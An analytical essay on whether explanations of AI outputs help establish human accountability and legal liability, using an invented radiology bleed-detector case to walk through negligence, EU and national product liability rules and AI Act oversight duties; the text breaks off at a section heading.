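# Human accountability for decisions made with AI support: whether explainability measures can support liability

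## Who answers for a decision made with AI advice

In an AI-supported decision, an AI system gives a prediction or recommendation and a person has the final say. Hospitals use such systems to search medical images for signs of cancer, employers use them to rank applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a convicted person will offend again. When one of these decisions goes wrong, law and professional rules usually hold the person who made it, or the institution that person works for, answerable. Explainability measures give people an account of why a system produced a particular output. They are meant to make it fair to hold the person answerable, and easier to prove the case, because the person could see the grounds for the advice, could have caught the error, and left a record of having looked. People who debate whether these measures achieve this use the main terms loosely, so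 definitions come first.

### Roles and terms

A provider develops the AI system or puts it on the market. A deployer, such as a hospital, a bank or a public office, uses it. A reviewer at the deployer receives the system's output and makes the final decision about a patient, a borrower or an applicant. Some reviewers contribute much more than others. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use ideas from computability theory to distinguish trivial monitoring, a single human action at the end, and close interaction between person and system. They conclude that legal status and safety vary greatly between setups. A radiologist who receives an alert and then signs a report is closest to the single action at the end.

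Accountability, responsibility, liability and culpability overlap in common use, as *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on responsible AI engineering, points out. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, such as a court, a regulator or a medical board. Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame or praise. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm, or to bear another legal sanction for it. They come apart in ordinary cases. A careless radiologist whose mistake happens to hurt nobody deserves some blame and owes no damages. A car's registered keeper may owe damages under a strict-liability rule, which requires no fault, without deserving any blame. (Negligence, where the claimant does have to show fault, and product liability, which reaches producers, divide the legal field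 further.)

The terms used to describe the system are also inconsistent. The philosopher Scott Robbins observed that Microsoft, Google, the World Economic Forum and the drafters of the EU's AI ethics guidelines all endorsed roughly the same principle under different names, including transparency, explainability and understandability. Stricter definitions help. Transparency is information about a system's purpose, data, accuracy, limits and use. Interpretability is a property of a model simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a short scoring list. An explanation is an account of why a system gave a particular output. Engineers can read it off an interpretable model or compute it afterwards for an opaque one, a distinction that *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) also makes. A hospital can easily have a manual stating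 that its system misses one bleed in ten, which is transparency, but no explanation of individual alerts, such as a coloured patch over the part of the scan that drove each one.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers have long held that moral responsibility depends on two conditions, which Coeckelbergh (2019) traces to Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. Under the control condition, the action has to originate in the agent, who acts voluntarily and with sufficient control. Under the knowledge, or epistemic, condition, the agent has to know what she is doing.

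*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) states the scheme more formally and makes causation a separate condition. An agent who performs action *a* with outcome *o* is responsible for *o* only if she had control over *a*, *a* caused *o*, and she believed that some alternative action *a′* would have let her avoid responsibility for *o*. The separate causation condition matters in practice because a person can have full control over an action that made no difference to the outcome. For example, a radiologist may freely ignore an alert about a patient whom no treatment could have saved.

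AI advice mainly makes it harder to meet the knowledge condition for responsibility. Aristotle lists the instrument a person is using among the things she can be ignorant of, and Coeckelbergh says philosophers often overlook this item. A judge who bases a sentence on a risk score without knowing how the software produced it does not know her instrument, and to that extent does not know what she is doing. She also cannot answer a defendant who asks why he received that sentence. For Coeckelbergh, explanations therefore serve both to inform the person who decides and to help that person answer to those affected. *Meaningful human control* (2021) similarly suggests that explainability may be essential for people to understand their responsibility at the time they make a decision.

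Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) use an invented case to make their argument in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Herbert, a human resources manager, rejects April, a Black woman, on the advice of an accredited hiring system. The system is biased, but Herbert has no reason to suspect so. He knows that he is rejecting an application but cannot know that he is discriminating. Since people are responsible for an action only under descriptions they could have known, he is not responsible for discriminating. If he were given an explanation showing that April's college, hobbies and postcode carried the most weight, he might recognise a historically Black college and a mostly Black neighbourhood, which would give him grounds to doubt the advice.

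In a second, harder version of the case, Herbert has read the applications himself and put April in his top three, on good but not conclusive grounds, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have picked up a pattern he missed, for instance that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation he cannot tell which, so whatever he decides will be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues argue that this creates a dilemma. The advice is pointless if the reviewer and the system agree, but if they disagree and the reviewer's own reasons are inconclusive, unexplained advice takes away the knowledge that would have made the reviewer responsible.

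The first half of that dilemma seems too hasty, since a concurring second opinion is worth something, as doctors who consult colleagues know. The second half is stronger, though Baum and colleagues concede it has limits. An explanation makes knowledge easier to gain but does not guarantee it, and if Herbert had never heard of historically Black colleges, he would miss the clue. A reviewer could also settle a disagreement by siding with whichever party has the better track record. Baum and colleagues reply that the records may be equally good, or hard to establish, since a company may struggle to find out whether it picked the best applicant. That reply is weaker in medicine, where a later scan or operation often reveals who was right. Their conclusion also concerns moral responsibility, and they leave open whether it applies to law.

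### The gap and the crumple zone

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, named the situation in which nobody meets both conditions. On his account, an operating manual transfers control from manufacturer to operator because it specifies what the machine will do. An operator who uses the machine as specified accepts responsibility for the results, and the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from the specification. For example, a candle's maker is to blame if it explodes, but the owner is to blame for burning the house down with a candle that worked normally. Machines that learn disrupt this division because neither party can predict what they will do. The responsibility gap is the class of machine actions for which nobody has enough control to take responsibility.

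One of Matthias's examples is a system that identifies lung cancer cells in biopsy images. A human expert could verify each diagnosis and answer for it, but Matthias dismissed this remedy in a footnote as trivial. The developers meant the system for places without a pathologist, and with an expert beside every machine, "nobody would need the machine in the first place." Hospitals and employers have since adopted this remedy on a large scale in the form of AI-supported decisions. Matthias also wrote that supervision is impossible when the machine has an informational advantage over its operator, a point that has held up better. A reviewer who cannot see what the system responded to is at that disadvantage even with full power to overrule it, and advocates of explainability hope to remove the disadvantage.

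One reason to keep a human reviewer is what philosophers call the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for a harm when dozens of people contributed to it. Baum and colleagues argue that developers and buyers may all be blameless, because even a well-tested system can fail when unusual features of a case combine. If a human has the final say, the injured person can easily identify at least one person who is plausibly to blame.

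The person who is easiest to identify may be the wrong one to hold accountable. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had limited control over, while the technology's reputation stays intact. Her main case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from an auxiliary tank, which stayed full throughout. They shut off the emergency pumps because they believed there was too much water. Newspapers reported human error. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on false readings in a room that other people had designed,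 at a plant whose managers had put off repairs.

Her example of the same mismatch in law comes from aviation. A US federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft and gives the pilot final authority over it. Courts have upheld this for decades, while autopilots have taken over most of the flying.

Crumple zones do not always form. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that no dose had been delivered. The technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses, and blame fell on the manufacturer. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to software. Her evidence, a few famous accidents and their press coverage, establishes that crumple zones occur but not how often. She writes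 about public perceptions of blame and does not address theories of legal liability.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how restricting operators' choices affects their sense of responsibility. In it, 274 online participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them selectable, depending on the participant's group. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a failure to judge. Participants with one selectable action had chosen more accurately in the earlier rounds, but they felt less responsible, less involved in causing the crash and less knowledgeable than participants who had a choice. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six options.

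All groups watched the same kind of flight video with the same sensor readings, so the people with one option had as much information about the drone as the others. People without a real choice seem to feel that they know less, which would mean that the two conditions are harder to supply separately than the philosophical scheme suggests. The study measured the feelings of volunteers who risked nothing, and a court would not ask how responsible the overseer felt. Faas and colleagues do give one warning relevant to real deployments: designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which let an overseer feel in charge without letting her prevent the harm.

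### Five links

An explanation can help show that a particular reviewer should answer for a particular decision only if it meets five conditions.

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually drove the system's output. Software can generate a plausible account that cites factors which played no part.
2. The reviewer understands it. End users do not want technical detail and would not expect to understand it, according to the studies that *Transparency and Accountability* summarises. The chapter also lists what radiologists asked about a cancer prognosis system, including how it compared with human experts and whether it had information they lacked. An explanation of a single output answers neither question.
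3. It helps the reviewer catch errors. A reviewer can understand an explanation and still follow wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance, or reject right advice, which they call under-reliance.
4. The reviewer has the time and authority to act. At Three Mile Island the operators knew that something was wrong and, on Elish's reading, had neither sufficient information nor sufficient authority to correct it.
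5. A record proves all this later. Where nobody can trace who did what and when, Coeckelbergh writes, there is a problem in attributing responsibility at all.

Each link can fail while the other four hold. A radiologist may read a faithful explanation, understand it and spot the system's mistake, but her hospital's protocol may not let her depart from the advice. Or she may do everything right but be unable to prove it when the patient sues three years later, because the software did not store what was on her screen. The losses also compound. If each link held in 90% (an invented figure) of the cases in which the earlier ones held, all five would hold in 59% of cases (0.9⁵).

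### An invented hospital

Suppose a hospital buys a system that flags head scans with signs of bleeding in the brain. The hospital is the deployer, the company that sells the system is the provider, and the radiologist who reads the scans is the reviewer. The figures here are invented. Of 1,000 scans, 50 show a bleed. The system flags 45 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950.

| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
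|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The system correctly flags 45 bleeds and correctly leaves 855 clear scans unflagged, so its accuracy is 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. That figure is a poor guide to what the radiologist faces, because software that never flagged anything would be right about 950 scans and score 95%.

Two other rates describe her position better. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is 95 of 140, or 68%. The false omission rate, the share of unflagged scans that contain a bleed, is 5 of 860, or 0.6%. The false discovery rate is high because bleeds are rare, even though the system catches 90% of bleeds and clears 90% of healthy scans. If 500 of the 1,000 scans showed a bleed, the same system would produce 450 true flags and 50 false ones, and its false discovery rate would drop to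 10%.

One of the five patients whose bleed was missed may sue because nobody treated it, and one of the 95 people who were falsely flagged may sue over unnecessary treatment. In both cases the radiologist had the final say and faced Herbert's problem of deciding between her own judgement and the system's.

Unlike Herbert, she has a track record to consult, but it only partly helps her. If she suspects a bleed on an unflagged scan, the odds against her are 171 to 1 going by the record, but that figure covers all unflagged scans, not just the few on which a radiologist noticed something. If she thinks a flag is false, she is probably right, since most flags are false, but a radiologist who dismissed every flag for that reason would miss 45 bleeds. An explanation adds something only if it helps her tell the 95 false flags from the 45 true ones, or the five missed bleeds from the 855 clear scans.

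## What a claimant must prove, and against whom

In one of the five cases where the system failed to flag a bleed, the radiologist saw no alert, read the scan and reported it as clear. The bleed grew overnight and the patient lost the use of her right arm. (These details are invented too.) She can try to recover damages from the radiologist, the hospital or the company that sold the system, and what she has to prove depends on whom she sues.

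| Defendant | Basis of the claim | Whose carelessness must she prove? |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | Negligence | The radiologist's |
| Hospital | Vicarious liability for its employee | The radiologist's |
| Hospital | Its own negligence | The hospital's, for example in testing the system or training staff |
| Company | Product liability | Nobody's, but she must prove a defect |

In every row she must also prove that she suffered damage and that the carelessness or defect caused it.

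English law is a useful place to start because *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) sets out how its existing rules apply to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote this legal statement for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology. The statement does not bind any court, but law firms expect judges to take notice of it.

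### Suing the radiologist

Tom Whittaker, a solicitor who advised the drafters, summarises negligence in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* as a duty of care, a failure to meet the required standard, and foreseeable harm that the failure caused. Duty and harm are easy to establish when a radiologist reports on a scan, because the radiologist owes the patient a duty of care and the medical records document the injury. The dispute is therefore about breach and causation. An explanation of the software's output would not help to prove duty or harm.

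Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* restates the English standard of care for professionals, which comes from two cases. Under *Bolam* (1957), professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts as proper. *Bolitho* (1998) added that this opinion must withstand logical analysis. According to JMW's *AI in the NHS*, the question for a doctor who relied on an AI tool is whether the reliance was reasonable, not whether the tool was wrong.

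An explanation could help either party on this point, depending on what was on the screen. Suppose the system displays a score for every scan and shades the regions that raised it. If the patient's scan had a score just below the alert threshold and a faint patch over the bleed, the patient can argue that the radiologist ignored a visible warning. If the score was close to zero and no region was shaded, the radiologist can argue that nothing on the display gave her reason to look twice. But if the system shades regions only when it raises an alert, an unflagged scan comes with no explanation. One of the 95 falsely flagged patients would be better placed, because the shading might cover something that any competent radiologist would recognise as harmless.

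A blank display is also a weak defence for a radiologist whose job was to read the scan herself. CMS's *A warning to those reporting on diagnostic imaging* describes *KJY v University College Hospital*, a non-AI case about x-rays and a missed hip problem. The court rejected a view in an expert witness's report, holding that "any suggestion that the whole image did not need to be reviewed was wrong." Under that ruling, a radiologist who looked only where the software had drawn a patch would be hard to defend.

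The patient can therefore bring a claim without either side needing to know why the system raised no alert. Her expert looks at the scan and says whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. The claim is no harder or easier to prove than it was before the hospital bought the system.

The software becomes relevant again if the radiologist argues that she reasonably relied on it. According to Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don't*, courts are then likely to examine whether someone entered the correct data, whether this was the right tool and what output to expect from it. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) reports the legal statement's view that a professional who does not understand a tool well enough will struggle to show reasonable care in using it. Most of this calls for transparency about the system in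 general. Knowing that 0.6% of unflagged scans contain a bleed would help the radiologist more than an explanation of one output, and her defence is harder if the hospital never gave her that figure.

She could also face a negligence claim for ignoring the system. Lavy and colleagues say that a professional may be negligent for *not* using AI where a competent colleague would have used it. One of their examples, reported in Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), is a radiologist who does without a highly effective tumour detector that was available at reasonable cost. A paper by Medical Protection, which protects doctors against claims, says that a clinician risks an allegation of negligence by rejecting good advice and risks becoming a "liability sink" by following bad advice (discussed in Phillips, *Doctors, Bots And The Buck*, 2026).

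### Causation and the missing comparison

To prove causation, the patient must show that a careful reading would probably have found the bleed and that prompt treatment would probably have saved the use of her arm, where "probably" means more likely than not. If 70 of 100 comparable patients keep the use of the arm when doctors treat them the same night, she succeeds on the second step. If only 40 do, she fails, and English courts do not generally award 40% of the damages for a lost chance in medical cases. An explanation of the AI output has no bearing on the recovery rate.

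It matters more when the alleged mistake is about the AI itself. Clyde & Co point out that a claimant must establish what would have happened with reasonable care, which is difficult if nobody can reproduce what the AI would have generated if used appropriately. According to Mills & Reeve, Lavy and colleagues expect experts to help by running different scenarios to test how the system arrived at its output. For an image classifier, experts could rerun the patient's scan with the brightness corrected or the bleed digitally enlarged. Such tests give the court an explanation after the event, even if the radiologist never had one. They require the original scan and the same version of the software, so they depend on what the hospital and the company kept.

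Suppose the patient argues that the hospital was negligent in buying a system without explanations. To use invented figures, radiologists using the system miss 10 of every 100 bleeds like hers without explanations and 7 with them. Explanations would therefore have prevented three of the ten misses, so the chance that they would have prevented hers is 30%, which is too low to prove causation on these figures alone. They would have to prevent more than half of the misses for a typical patient to prove causation this way. Evidence about her own scan could change the odds, for example if the system had responded to a scratch on the image and an explanation would have revealed this.

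English law has two doctrines for cases in which the ordinary test of causation fails. In *Fairchild*, claimants with an asbestos cancer could not show which of several exposures had caused it, and the House of Lords accepted proof that a defendant's breach had materially increased the risk. Under the second doctrine, where several wrongdoers each contributed to a single harm and no contribution was decisive alone, it may be enough that a defendant "materially contributed to the damage." Lavy and colleagues see no reason in principle why courts could not apply these doctrines to AI, and they think its opacity is no worse than other problems courts have faced. They may be right about doctrine, but that is less help to a patient who has to pay an expert to find out how an image classifier failed.

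### Suing the hospital

An employer is vicariously liable when an employee commits a wrong at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Software is not a legal person and cannot commit a wrong, so the hospital is vicariously liable for the radiologist's careless use of the system but not for the system's errors. Vicarious liability lets the patient sue a defendant with more money, but the patient must still prove the same things as in a claim against the radiologist.

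She can also allege that the hospital itself was careless. Mills & Reeve list failures from the legal statement, including too little due diligence, too little testing for the intended task, and inadequate human oversight. A hospital that never checked the system on scans from its own machines would be vulnerable to this claim, and the patient would want the hospital's test results more than an explanation of her own scan.

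English hospitals also owe patients a "non-delegable" duty. A hospital can give the work to someone else but remains liable if that person does it carelessly. Lavy and colleagues say that an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, cannot escape liability for a defect in a diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), this is likely to hold even if the trust was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. Clyde & Co still expect defendants to argue that if a clinician reasonably relied on an output that turned out wrong, nobody breached a duty and the claim fails.

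These positions seem compatible if the developer was careless, because the trust is then liable for the developer's fault. If nobody was careless and the system made one of its expected misses, the patient may well get nothing in negligence. English courts have heard very few AI liability cases, so it is uncertain how they would treat that situation. A trust that pays can try to recover from the developer under the purchase contract or the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. An explanation could then help the trust, since it would have to show that the fault lay in the software and not with its own staff.

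### Suing the company under the EU directive

Product liability is attractive to the patient because she does not have to prove that the company was careless. In Great Britain, however, product liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover software sold on its own. Clyde & Co suggest that radiology equipment with AI built in might count as a product. So two patients with identical missed bleeds could have different claims if one hospital bought a scanner with the software built in and the other downloaded the software separately.

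The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, removes that distinction by defining software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. Patients treated with a system from 2025 therefore remain under the old rules, even if the hospital is still using it after that date. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) notes that the new rules also cover cloud services and that providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A hospital can also be the manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, or substantially modifies one and puts it into service.

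A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the design, the instructions, foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning. For a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage", the court also considers any failure to prevent it. A patient could argue that a bleed detector is such a product, like a smoke alarm. The company would answer that its manual gave a miss rate of one in ten, so the hospital should have expected an occasional miss.

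To counter that answer, the patient needs to show a pattern in the misses. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that 44 of the hospital's 50 bleeds were in common locations and the system missed one of them, while six were at the base of the skull and it missed four. The overall miss rate is still 10%, but the rate for patients like her is 67%. She can show this without anyone having to explain an individual output. Six scans are too few to settle the matter, but they give a court good reason to ask for the company's own test data.

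Articles 9 and 10 of the directive govern the next stage of the claim. If the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court can also order a party to present the evidence "in an easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. This is a kind of duty to explain, because a company could have to turn its log files into something a judge can follow. However, the duty applies only in the lawsuit and doesn't help the radiologist at the time of the decision.

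The patient still has to prove defect, damage and causation, but she can get help from presumptions, all of which the company may rebut.

| What the court finds | What it then presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | The company withholds its test results |
| The product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | The company skipped a required test |
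| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect | The software crashed and marked the scan as clear |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect | Causation | A system blind to one kind of bleed leaves such a bleed untreated |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both | Nobody can trace the error, but test data point to a fault |

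The last row is the most relevant to opaque models, and the patient must satisfy both of its conditions. A neural network whose output no expert can trace probably counts as excessive technical difficulty. But opacity alone does not make a defect *likely*, so she also needs evidence like the skull-base figures. If she has it, the company must show that the system was sound or that its failure made no difference.

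An explanation then mainly helps the company. If the company can show that the patient moved during the scan and that the blur caused the low score, it may be able to rebut the presumption, especially if the manual warned against blurred scans. If it cannot explain the output, it loses one possible defence. But an explanation may also hurt the company. If the score turns out to depend on a text label from one type of scanner, the patient may be able to prove the defect without the presumption. In either case, the court would have to be satisfied that the explanation is faithful to how the system produced the score, since the company has a financial reason to prefer a convenient one.

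Opacity may help the company in one respect. A defence in Article 11 covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time. The company might say that no one can inspect millions of numerical weights for a blind spot. The patient would reply that ordinary testing on skull-base scans would have revealed the blind spot, even though nobody could have explained it. Her reply seems the better one for any defect that appears as a pattern of errors. (Member states may also keep or introduce rules, within limits, that exclude this defence.)

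These presumptions do not apply to a negligence claim against the radiologist, because the directive leaves fault-based claims to other law. However, Article 13 prevents the company from reducing its liability to the patient by pointing to the act or omission of a third party, such as the radiologist. If a defect and a careless reading together caused the injury, the company can owe the whole amount and may then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law. Such a rule would make the radiologist less of a crumple zone in Elish's sense, at least as regards who pays the patient.

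The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not pure economic loss. This limits its use outside medicine. April, the job applicant whom Herbert rejected, could not use it to claim lost wages, and someone whom a bank wrongly refused a loan could not use it to claim the resulting financial loss.

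The patient must also sue within three years of the day she knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. If nobody told her that software had screened her scan, that period may start later. A separate limit of ten years runs from the date the product reached the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. If a system entered the market in March 2027, a patient scanned in 2036 would normally have to sue by March 2037.

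### Germany and Italy

Germany implemented the directive in a new Product Liability Act, promulgated on 27 October 2026 and effective from 9 December. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that parliament made one important change to the government's draft by letting courts order disclosure from third parties as well as defendants. These third parties include suppliers, software firms and market surveillance authorities. A patient suing the company could presumably ask for records from a hospital she is not suing. If a third party refuses, the court may impose penalties but does not presume a defect, since that presumption applies only when the defendant withholds evidence.

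The German act also lets a court appoint an expert to examine whether evidence needs to stay confidential. While the court decides how much to admit, only the other side's lawyers see the material. Source code and training data are obvious candidates for this protection. This weakens the standard objection that explaining AI systems in court would reveal trade secrets to competitors.

Italy went further by changing the rules for fault-based claims as well. Legislative Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, applies to contractual and non-contractual claims for damage from the use of AI, according to a law firm's commentary republished on Mondaq. A claimant who makes her case plausible, including the link between the AI output and her injury, can ask the court to order disclosure of system logs, technical documentation and information on human oversight. If her opponent refuses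 without justification to disclose documents that the EU's AI Act specifies, the court may treat her allegations as admitted. For other material, it may draw inferences from an unjustified refusal.

So an Italian patient gets procedural help when she sues the hospital or the radiologist, whereas the directive gives her that help only against the company. The logs might show that the radiologist spent six seconds on the scan, or that the hospital gave the radiologist 200 scans to read that day.

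The decree also presumes causation when the damage results from a breach of the AI Act. Compliance with the act, even with a certificate, does not by itself exclude liability. The presumption will be of limited use to hospital patients for now, because the AI Act's main duties on logging and human oversight are part of its rules for high-risk systems, which the EU has postponed until 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Italy has also created a criminal offence covering organisations that use a high-risk system professionally and intentionally omit the required human oversight, if this endangers life or safety.

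### The dispute over an AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed EU-wide rules similar to the Italian civil rules. Its AI Liability Directive would have given claimants in fault-based cases access to evidence about high-risk systems and a rebuttable presumption linking a defendant's fault to the AI output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

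Even if the proposal had passed, it would have done little for the patient's claim against the radiologist. One of its recitals excluded cases in which an AI system only gives advice and a human then assesses it and acts. The Commission reasoned that the damage in such cases can be traced to a human act, so causation is no harder to prove than without AI. That is largely true when the question is whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. It is less convincing in Herbert's situation, where the human act is clear but nobody can tell whether the advice behind it was discriminatory.

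On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to revive the directive. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right said the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green, compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, for which everyone holds the manufacturer liable.

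Each side's argument leaves something out. Kokalari's rulebook sets duties for companies and allows regulators to fine them, but it does not give an injured patient a claim for damages. Van Sparrentak's charger example falls under product liability, which the 2024 directive already extends to software. Her stronger point is that a new act should cover the testing and development of AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, says several members of parliament have a similar concern, that neither people nor businesses are fully protected when companies' experiments cause harm. Recent incidents with autonomous AI agents prompted much of this debate, so a revived directive might concentrate on systems that act alone and again leave out decisions in which a person has the final say.

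### Reform in Great Britain

The new EU directive does not apply in Great Britain, though Northern Ireland has to implement it. The Law Commission, the statutory body that recommends law reform for England and Wales, has begun a review of product liability. Its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) include the question of whether software should count as a product. According to the law firm Freshfields, they also include the concern that "AI is opaque even to experts or AI developers", which makes a defect hard to prove.

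*Product liability* summarises the provisional proposals that the Commission published on 8 October 2026. They would extend strict liability to software and AI systems, whether supplied on a device or by download. Responses are due by 14 January 2027, and a final report should follow late that year. The government would then have to decide whether to legislate.

For cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, the Commission proposes a mechanism that differs from the EU's. According to Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?*, the defendant could either accept the alleged defect and pay damages starting at 50%, which the court could adjust, or take on the burden of rebutting a presumption of defect. If full damages for the patient's injury were £800,000, the company could accept the defect at a starting point of £400,000, or try to show that its system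 was sound and risk paying the full sum.

This mechanism would put a rough price on being unable to explain a system. A company would be more inclined to accept the discount, rather than fight the claim, if it lacked good evidence of why the scan scored low. The patient would avoid an expensive dispute over a neural network but might receive half of what she lost. Her negligence claim against the radiologist would be unchanged.

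### The United States

American malpractice law has the same elements of duty, breach, causation and damage, and is mostly state law. A patient normally needs an expert to tell the jury what a competent radiologist would have done, because jurors cannot judge a departure from a technical standard they do not understand, as IRMI's *AI can define standard of care in the courtroom* explains. Precedent on AI advice is scarce, and the standard of care is unsettled. It appears similarly unsettled for lawyers. Christopher Hart, a Boston attorney, says in Minnesota Lawyer's *Experts foresee legal malpractice risk for those who eschew AI* (2026) that he knows of cases about lawyers misusing AI but of no malpractice claim for failing to use it, because such claims have no clearly defined standard of care.

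The learned intermediary doctrine may be an obstacle to a claim against the company. Courts developed it for prescription drugs and later applied it to medical devices. Manufacturers normally have to warn the people their products might injure, but under this doctrine a drug maker meets its duty by adequately warning the doctor, who knows the patient and can weigh the risks. If the doctor received an adequate warning but prescribed carelessly, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

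In the case of the missed bleed, the company could use the doctrine to argue that it had told the hospital and its radiologists about the one-in-ten miss rate. A display that explained each output would strengthen this defence, since the company could add that the radiologist was able to see the grounds for the output. The patient could reply that the doctrine assumes the doctor can use the warning. A radiologist cannot work out which unflagged scan to distrust from a general miss rate or from an explanation she cannot interpret.

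The doctrine also fits imperfectly in other ways. A doctor chooses a drug for a particular patient, whereas the hospital bought this system and runs it on every head scan. The doctrine also concerns failures to warn, so it would not normally defeat a claim that the system's design was defective. If American courts do extend it to diagnostic software, the company's liability for inadequate warnings will depend largely on what it told the radiologist. Under the EU directive, by contrast, her mistake does not reduce what the company owes the patient for a defect.

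## What must be explained, and to whom

Several laws set in advance what a company must tell the radiologist and what other people are entitled to know. These laws serve four audiences, and an explanation that helps one may be useless to another. A coloured patch over a scan helps a radiologist who can read the scan underneath, but her patient could learn little from it, and a regulator would rather see test results for thousands of scans.

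| Audience | Main rules | What someone must disclose | What this should make possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | AI Act, Articles 13, 14 and 26; US device law | The system's purpose, accuracy and limits, and help with interpreting its output | Noticing and overriding wrong advice |
| Affected person | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22; AI Act, Article 86; US credit law | The reasons for the decision, or the AI system's part in it | Correcting data and contesting the decision |
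| Regulator | AI Act; US device law | How the provider built and tested the system | Keeping unsafe systems off the market |
| Court | GDPR; rules on evidence | The underlying material, including trade secrets | Deciding a dispute |

(The GDPR is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main law on personal data.)

### The reviewer under the AI Act

Most of the AI Act's demanding duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including recruitment and credit scoring, so it covers the system that advised Herbert to reject April. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, and the head-scan software would normally be high-risk because it falls under one of them, the law on medical devices.

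Article 13 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Most of these duties concern the system as a whole. The duty to explain single outputs is weaker, since the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". A bleed detector that shows only an alert could arguably comply if the manual explains to the radiologist what an alert means and how often it is wrong.

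Under Article 14, the provider must make effective human oversight possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

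The article mentions automation bias particularly for systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers. But it requires only awareness, and a radiologist who knows about automation bias can still follow a wrong alert. A provider could point to a warning in the manual and a slide in the training course, but the article leaves open the empirical question of whether either changes what radiologists do.

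Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article does not mention time, but a radiologist with 200 scans to read in a day could reasonably argue that "support" includes enough time to look at them.

None of these three articles applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to unfinished technical standards and official guidelines. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally need not comply until their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply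 by August 2030. A private hospital that buys its software in 2027 may therefore use it for years without a manual that meets Article 13.

One duty concerning staff already applies, though the same regulation weakened it. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. According to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now have to take measures to support AI literacy, and authorities will judge them on those measures rather than on the level their staff reach.

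### Explaining a product out of device regulation

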